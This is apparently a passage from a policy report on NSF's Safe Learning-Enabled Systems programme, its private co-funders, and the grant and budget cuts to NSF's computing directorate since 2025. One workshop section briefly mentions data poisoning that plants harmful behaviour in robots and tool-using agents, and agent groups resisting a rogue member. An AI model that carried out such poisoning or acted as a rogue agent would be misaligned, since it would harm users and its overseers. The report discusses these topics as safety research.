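NSF does not appear to have announced the second round as a group, so its total is harder to establish. Individual grants run from October 2024 to September 2027. One, number 2415479, went to Kyriakos Vamvoudakis at Georgia Tech to combine controllers that use an explicit model of their surroundings with ones that learn by trial and error. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes the project on CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled physical systems. The grant was worth $400,000, according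 to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. CPS-VO also lists grant number 2416835, which supports Tianyi Zhang at Purdue, who is testing and repairing autonomous-vehicle software in near-collisions.

### Two projects at the University of Pennsylvania

Penn's synergy project aims to train a robot to cook pasta and set a table safely. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes the plan. The researchers first write the task in a logical language, specifying what the robot must do, in what order, and what it must avoid. They attach pictures to the terms so that the robot can recognise boiling water or a spill. The robot then learns by reinforcement learning, guided by this specification. A monitor checks its progress while it works. The team also looks for situations in which the robot will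 fail, first in simulation and later in a mock kitchen.

The word "conformal" in the project's title refers to a statistical method for putting reliable error margins around a model's predictions. Suppose a robot's camera estimates where a cup is. Researchers measure the error in 99 test scenes and rank the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th is three centimetres, the robot allows for the cup being anywhere within three centimetres of the estimate. In a new scene of the same kind, that area will contain the cup at least 90 per cent of the time. In general, with *n* test cases and a permitted error rate α, the margin is the error whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method works with any neural network, however opaque.

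It has two weaknesses that matter for safety. The guarantee holds only if new scenes resemble the test scenes, and a stranger's kitchen may not resemble them. Errors also build up over a long task. If each of ten steps has a 1 per cent chance of falling outside its margin, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 10 per cent. A robot of this kind therefore also needs monitoring and stress tests.

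Nikolai Matni, who leads the foundation project, told Mallon that his team uses "end-to-end" differently, to mean the whole cycle of designing and using a system. Before release, the researchers vary the training conditions and look for the worst cases they can foresee. Once in use, the system has to detect when it is outside its experience and balance caution against the value of learning more. What it learns goes into the next design. The team also wants a theory of which data matter most for safety, since a four-legged robot learns more from one slip on oil than from hours on flat ground.

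Matni said of the early rounds, "I'm okay with losing a few robots." Accepting such losses is reasonable for a search-and-rescue machine on a test course, but would be harder to justify where the first failure could injure a patient.

Published results are so far hard to attribute to the programme. Mallon wrote in December 2023, when the work had barely started, and the grantees' later workshop report covers their discussions rather than their findings. Each team's public outcomes report is due within 120 days of its grant's end. The report for a three-year project that began in October 2023 would be due by about the end of January 2027, and the report for a four-year project a year later.

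### What grantees thought was missing

NSF required SLES grantees to meet every year. On 26 February 2025 they gathered at Penn with a wider group of researchers. Most grantees had a background in control theory, formal methods (the mathematical checking of software) or cyber-physical systems (in which computers run physical equipment), so specialists in machine learning theory and language models were also invited. The organiser and discussion leaders set out the conclusions in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu, Durrett and colleagues, 2025).

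The participants could not agree on one definition of safety. Some took it to mean that a system stays within set limits, as when a drone never hits the ceiling. Others took it to mean that a system withstands attack, or that people can understand its behaviour and limits. They agreed, however, that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care. The participants wanted shared benchmarks and specification languages that could express such differences.

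Existing methods of checking AI also have gaps. Formal verification gives the strongest guarantees, but it does not scale well to large models and is hard to apply to properties that are difficult to express mathematically. Statistical methods suit large models better, but they can miss rare events and become unreliable when conditions change. Testing offers no guarantees. One working group warned that designing for exaggerated worst cases could make a system so cautious that it became less safe.

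The report also covered the attacks that the SLES call had excluded. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful behaviour through the training data. According to the report, researchers had paid too little attention to this attack in robots and in AI agents that use software tools. The report also raised the questions of how groups of agents might resist a rogue member and whether models that reason at length are easier or harder to attack.

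Alur and colleagues concluded that safety research deserves public money because companies find it hard to profit from safety. The economic argument is sound, though Alur leads the kitchen-robot project and many of the participants would benefit from another programme.

### Robots before language models

A critic could fairly say that SLES funded the wrong systems. Its first call for proposals came out three months after ChatGPT, but only two of the 11 first-round projects were clearly about generative AI. The two second-round grants described above are about control and vehicles.

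The call did not exclude language models, since it covered "foundational" systems with many later uses and the inspection of a model's internal logic. But the evidence it required suited robotics. An engineer can specify that a drone must stay two metres from a wall and test whether it does. There is no comparable specification for a harmless conversation, and Alur and colleagues acknowledged that safety is less well defined for chatbots. University teams could also experiment more easily on their own robots than on the largest commercial models. NSF has not published how many proposals on language models it received, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers marked such proposals down or few researchers submitted them.

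The programme's stated concern was AI growing rapidly in size and capability, but language models, the clearest examples, had only a small place in the first round of awards. One defence of the awards is that robots and power grids can injure people and AI companies have less reason to study them. Methods such as conformal prediction can also carry over to language models. Still, NSF could have reserved some awards for language models, or accepted weaker guarantees for systems whose safety nobody yet knows how to specify.

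### Private donors and the public agenda

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler objected to the Amazon partnership in *Nature* in May 2019. He wrote that companies "cannot retain the power they have gained to frame research" on how their systems affect society (reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI*, 2019). He called for public funding of independent research and urged governments to make companies share data with researchers, as AIwire (2019) reported.

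NSF's main safeguard was to keep the choice of winners to itself. The partners' other rights differed considerably:

| | Amazon (2019 call) | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures (2023 call) |
|---|---|---|
| Decides awards | No | No |
| Observes the review | No | Yes |
| Sees proposals | No, only summary figures | Yes, with unattributed reviews |
| Pays | Researchers directly | NSF, which makes the grants |
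| Receives NSF project reports | No, but may require its own | Yes |
| Licence to inventions | Yes | None required |

NSF kept Amazon further from the review than it kept the charitable donors, which makes sense because Amazon sells AI and could gain from reading competitors' ideas. But a philanthropy can also benefit from seeing proposals, which could help it decide whom to fund next. Applicants to the SLES call could not withhold a proposal from the donors, whereas applicants under one theme of the later institutes call could refuse a particular partner's money.

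These rules do not address Benkler's complaint, which was about who frames the questions. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* even presented that as an advantage, arguing that framing research around real data and systems would help technology companies apply the results quickly. The fairness projects that Nextgov listed include subjects that could embarrass the industry, such as bias in hiring and criminal justice, but it is unclear which questions were left out of the call.

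The donors' influence on SLES was probably that the programme existed at all. Open Philanthropy filed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI, one of its focus areas. If the donors gave only $5 million, NSF planned to put in $15 million of its own, some of which might otherwise have gone to other research. The solicitation does not identify who proposed the theme or wrote its description, and NSF could easily publish that information for any co-funded programme.

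This can be called steering only to a limited extent, because SLES was to spend $10 million a year, less than 2 per cent of NSF's stated investment in AI. The awards also do not look like a donor's choices, since a funder worried about advanced AI would be unlikely to pick so many projects on vehicles and robots. NSF's control of selection seems to have kept the donors from choosing the projects, but it also made the programme serve their purpose less well.

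### After SLES

SLES ended after two years, as NSF had planned. But Alur and colleagues called the 2023 and 2024 competitions the "first two iterations", which suggests that some grantees hoped for a third. NSF has since archived the programme, and there appears to be no direct successor, since the programme's page, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, lists none.

Researchers can still propose safety work to CISE's general programmes, and the new Cyber, Physical and Intelligent Systems section covers the subject. Their proposals compete with those on every other topic in the programme. The programmes set aside no fixed sum for safety and do not require each proposal to define it. The Strengthening AI theme of the 2023 institutes call came closest to continuing the work on language models and other general systems, but it led to only one institute, at Brown.

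## What the cuts since 2025 have done to the directorate's AI funding

"Cuts" at NSF can mean grants that NSF ended early, new grants it did not make, staff who left, or budgets the President proposed. So far, CISE has probably lost the most from the shortage of new grants. The largest cut, 62.9 per cent of CISE's budget, is only a proposal.

### Terminated grants

NSF began terminating large numbers of grants in April 2025. It said they no longer fit its priorities, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and misinformation as examples of topics that didn't fit. Its list of 21 May 2025 had 1,752 terminated grants worth $1.4 billion.

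CISE's share of the terminated grants was fairly small. *NSF Summary*, by Grant Witness, a project that tracks disrupted federal grants, lists 85 CISE terminations worth $44.6 million. That was 8 per cent of the 1,043 grants in the summary and 7 per cent of their value. The STEM Education directorate lost 417 grants worth $322.7 million. The summary is undated, but its total suggests it predates NSF's May list, so CISE's final count is probably higher.

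*An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution* (Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami, 2025) counted 1,986 terminations in later Grant Witness data. Using a keyword search, it classed 68.3 per cent of the terminated grants as focused on DEI, and 56.7 per cent of those from CISE. Keywords can't prove why NSF ended a grant, but more than two-fifths of CISE's terminated grants had no obvious connection with DEI.

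The counts also differ because they measure different things. NSF's $1.4 billion appears to be the full value of the grants. Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) puts the loss at $693 million, because it counts only money NSF had not yet paid and leaves out grants NSF later reinstated. If NSF ends a $1 million grant after paying $600,000, the loss is $1 million by the first method and $400,000 by the second, or zero by the second if a court then restores the grant.

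Courts restored some grants. In June 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered NSF to reinstate terminated grants to University of California researchers. In August she applied the order to about 300 grants that NSF had just suspended at UCLA during the administration's dispute with the university. A judge in New York refused a similar request from 16 states.

Grant Witness's summary is organised by directorate, so it doesn't show whether CISE's 85 included an AI institute or a fairness or safety award. Research on algorithmic bias was an obvious candidate because its abstracts share much of their vocabulary with DEI work. UCLA was a partner in one of the SLES projects on generative AI, and NSF may have suspended that grant with the others. An institute can also lose its funding without a termination, as AI2ES did when NSF refused to renew it.

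### Fewer new awards

NSF made 10,937 awards in FY2024, 8,647 in FY2025 and 6,218 in FY2026, according to Grant Witness figures in the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026). Agarwal (2026) broke down the shortfall by directorate for the Association of American Universities in *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*. In July 2026, CISE was 43 per cent below its recent average, but several other directorates were much further below theirs.

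| | Grants in FY2026, to 5 July | Average at that point, FY2021 to FY2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of NSF | 2,179 | 5,865 | −63% |
| CISE | 474 | 838 | −43% |
| Mathematical and Physical Sciences | 550 | 1,350 | −59% |
| Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences | 38 | 357 | −89% |
| STEM Education | 45 | 500 | −91% |

CISE's shortfall probably shrank later in the summer, since the shortfall for the whole agency had narrowed to about 45 per cent by the end of September. Granted's *NSF's Biggest AI Funding Door Closes September 10* (2026) gives the same 474 grants for 19 August, but it appears to repeat the July figure, because the number of grants across NSF more than doubled in those six weeks.

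Even so, the missing grants probably account for more lost funding than the terminations do. The 85 terminated grants averaged $525,000. If the 364 missing grants had been of similar size, they would have been worth about $190 million, more than four times the total for the terminated grants.

In FY2025 NSF made fewer new grants than the year before, although it spent about as much. NSF pays many grants in yearly instalments, but in 2025 it paid more of them in full in advance, which is called "forward funding". Suppose a programme has $10 million a year and makes five-year grants of $1 million each. Instalments on its 40 existing grants cost $8 million this year. With the remaining $2 million it can start ten new grants if it pays by instalments, but only two if it pays in full.

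Ross (2026) found in *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* that new awards in FY2025 had total budgets of about $6 billion, over a quarter less than the year before. *Science* reported that new continuing grants, which NSF pays in instalments, fell from 2,600 to 1,100. An NSF employee told the journal that the agency was reducing its future commitments in case the President's proposed cut went through.

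Forward funding protects researchers who already have a grant, since a later budget cut can't take back money that NSF has paid. But it also meant that the President's request reduced the number of new grants before Congress had voted on the request. Congress rejected the request, but junior faculty still had fewer grants to compete for, despite NSF's assurances.

NSF also ended FY2026 with more than $1 billion unspent. It committed $6.4 billion to research, down from $8.3 billion. By mid-September it had made about 6,200 awards, and it made hardly any in the remaining two weeks. Quinn (2026) explained in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF did not have to return the balance to the Treasury because it has two years to spend its research money.

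An NSF spokesperson said the agency had carried the money over for priorities "aligned with broader administration initiatives". *Nature* had reported earlier that NSF was holding back about $1 billion for Grand Research Challenges, a White House initiative. The initiative's subjects include AI and advanced materials, according to Granted. Some of the withheld money may therefore return to AI research, but on themes set by the White House. Granted also reported that in July NSF took back about $300 million from two unnamed directorates, and that programme officers had to withdraw more than 150 proposals they had already recommended.

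For most AI researchers, the main route to CISE money is Future Computing Research, a call that covers 11 programmes, from algorithms to human-centred computing. CISE expects to make 400 to 600 awards under it, worth about $280 million. About 22 per cent of proposals to CISE succeeded in FY2024. Granted, which sells software to applicants, estimates that the rate could now be in the low teens. That estimate assumes a steady number of proposals and a year as poor as the July figures implied.

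### Lost staff

NSF dismissed 168 people in February 2025, about a tenth of its staff, and reinstated roughly half of them in March. Losing rotators probably changed CISE more, since NSF planned to cut its temporary staff by 81 per cent. Hager, Zegura and Da Silva also left the directorate.

Some universities told AAU that payments were late because agencies had lost the staff who handled them. One university's pending NSF proposals had been waiting 207 days on average, and its successful ones had taken 395 days. A researcher at another university was told to expect two grants in spring 2025 that never arrived, and had to let go a senior postdoctoral researcher and a full-time research assistant. Shortages of staff and money both cause delays, and these accounts don't show how much each contributed.

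### What the President asked for and what Congress enacted

The President requested $3.9 billion for NSF for FY2026. Congress enacted $8.75 billion, in a law signed on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year. Granted quotes a provision that no directorate's funding should fall more than 5 per cent below its FY2024 level. The provision ruled out a cut to CISE as large as the President wanted, but NSF still ended the year with over $1 billion unspent.

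The President proposed cuts again in April 2026. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) would cut CISE by a larger percentage than the agency as a whole, and AI by a smaller percentage.

| | FY2025 plan | FY2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF in total | About $8.8bn | About $4.0bn | −55% |
| CISE | $932.72m | $346.27m | −62.9% |
| AI across NSF | $965.18m | $655.23m | −32.1% |

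The AI figure covers every directorate, and CISE's own budget also pays for other things, such as networks and supercomputers. Researchers would have $310 million a year less for AI, although its share of NSF's discretionary budget would grow from 10.9 to 16.5 per cent. The administration can therefore fairly say that it favours AI over other subjects.

The request could also leave the head of CISE with a much smaller say in NSF's AI research, even though AI has become a higher priority. NSF-wide spending on AI would exceed CISE's entire budget by $309 million, so at least 47 per cent of that spending would have to come from other parts of NSF, compared with at least 3 per cent in the FY2025 plan.

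Congress had not settled the FY2027 budget by early December 2026. House appropriators backed a 20 per cent cut to NSF, which would leave it with about $7 billion. The Senate committee's draft of 12 November would give NSF a modest increase, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026). A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Both chambers' figures are far above the President's, so a cut of 62.9 per cent to CISE looks unlikely.

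### Who was left to decide

NSF has not had a confirmed director since Sethuraman Panchanathan resigned in April 2025. Brian Stone, who has run the agency since then, plans to retire at the end of 2026, according to a staff memo described in *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (Zhang, 2026). Rebecca Keiser, the acting chief of staff, was due to leave before him.

In April 2026 the administration also dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, according to a member who spoke to CBS News (*Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*). The board had set the policies that the head of CISE worked under. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, traces part of the board's weakness to 2012, when Congress stopped requiring Senate confirmation for its members and the research community raised little objection.

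The President has nominated Jim O'Neill, a former health official, as NSF director. *NSF Faces Another Leadership Shake-Up as Top Officials Prepare to Depart* (2026), by COSSA, an association of social science organisations, reports concern among researchers that he has no experience of scientific research. The Senate health committee scheduled a vote on him for 18 November 2026 without holding a hearing. Two Democratic senators objected to this in a letter, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Baldwin Call on Chair Cassidy to Hold Hearing* (2026).

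Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs the health committee, then cancelled the vote on O'Neill before it took place. STAT, as quoted in Political Wire's *Bill Cassidy Cancels Vote On Trump Nominee* (2026), nevertheless reported that the panel had "rejected" him. Cassidy opposed the nomination because he thought O'Neill, while acting head of the Centers for Disease Control, had failed to counter irresponsible statements by the health secretary.

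The White House still appeared to support O'Neill a few days later, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026). The next Senate, which Democrats will control, will probably decide whether to confirm him. The Senate returns unconfirmed nominations when a Congress ends, so the President would have to nominate him again. NSF is therefore likely to start 2027 with another acting director.

### New AI programmes

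NSF has also started new AI programmes during the same period. The state and regional computing hubs and the NAIRR operations centre will give researchers better access to computers but, unlike ordinary CISE grants, they won't pay for students or professors' research time. NSF has joined the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, and its STEM Education directorate has made the first awards under a scholarship scheme for AI and cybersecurity.

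AI Forge is closer to the work that SLES supported. NSF launched it in June 2026 with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to fund one-year university projects at about $750,000 to $3 million each. Its three subjects are interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), AI control (limiting the harm a model can do if it misbehaves) and robustness against attackers, which SLES had excluded. These subjects suit language models better than SLES's requirement for end-to-end guarantees did. But AI Forge has a national security purpose, and one year is short for a doctoral student who needs several years of support.

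The announced sums are also small compared with the losses. The hubs and the operations centre total $135 million over several years, while the FY2027 request would cut NSF's AI research funding by more than twice that amount in a single year.

### The dispute over the cuts

The administration presents its changes as a better use of public money. Stone wrote that NSF's core mission had not changed, but that industry and philanthropy now play a growing part in research, so NSF should manage its grants as a portfolio and seek "the highest return on our investments". The argument is stronger for AI than for most sciences, because companies already pay to develop the largest models, but it is weaker for theory, safety and the training of students, which companies have less reason to fund.

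The day after Stone's statement, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, condemned "radical changes" to NSF initiatives (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Radical Changes to NSF Initiatives*, 2026). Sally Kornbluth, the president of MIT, warned that the public would feel the effects only years later, when there were fewer new ideas and fewer trained people. "It's really our future that's being mortgaged at this point," she said. Kurose had made much the same case for computing to Congress in 2018. Zegura, as acting head of CISE, mentioned the budget only in passing, as one would expect from an official who had to carry out the policy.

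Universities have a financial interest in warning about the cuts, and some critics have gone beyond the evidence. In June 2026 Ross compared the year's progress with 1973, when NSF made about 1,700 awards, but NSF went on to make more than three times that many. It also awarded a record 2,599 graduate fellowships. But the critics are right about the main fact, that NSF made 43 per cent fewer awards in FY2026 than two years earlier. Stone's case for a better portfolio doesn't explain why NSF needed to leave over $1 billion unspent while it changed direction.

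Congress has so far protected NSF's budget better than its grantmaking. The National Institutes of Health spent its whole external research budget of about $34 billion in FY2026, despite a slow start. Ross told AIP that the difference between the agencies showed how much the conditions in spending laws matter. The funding amounts and protective conditions for FY2027 were still under negotiation, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The Senate's larger budget would help CISE's applicants little if NSF could again carry over the extra money.
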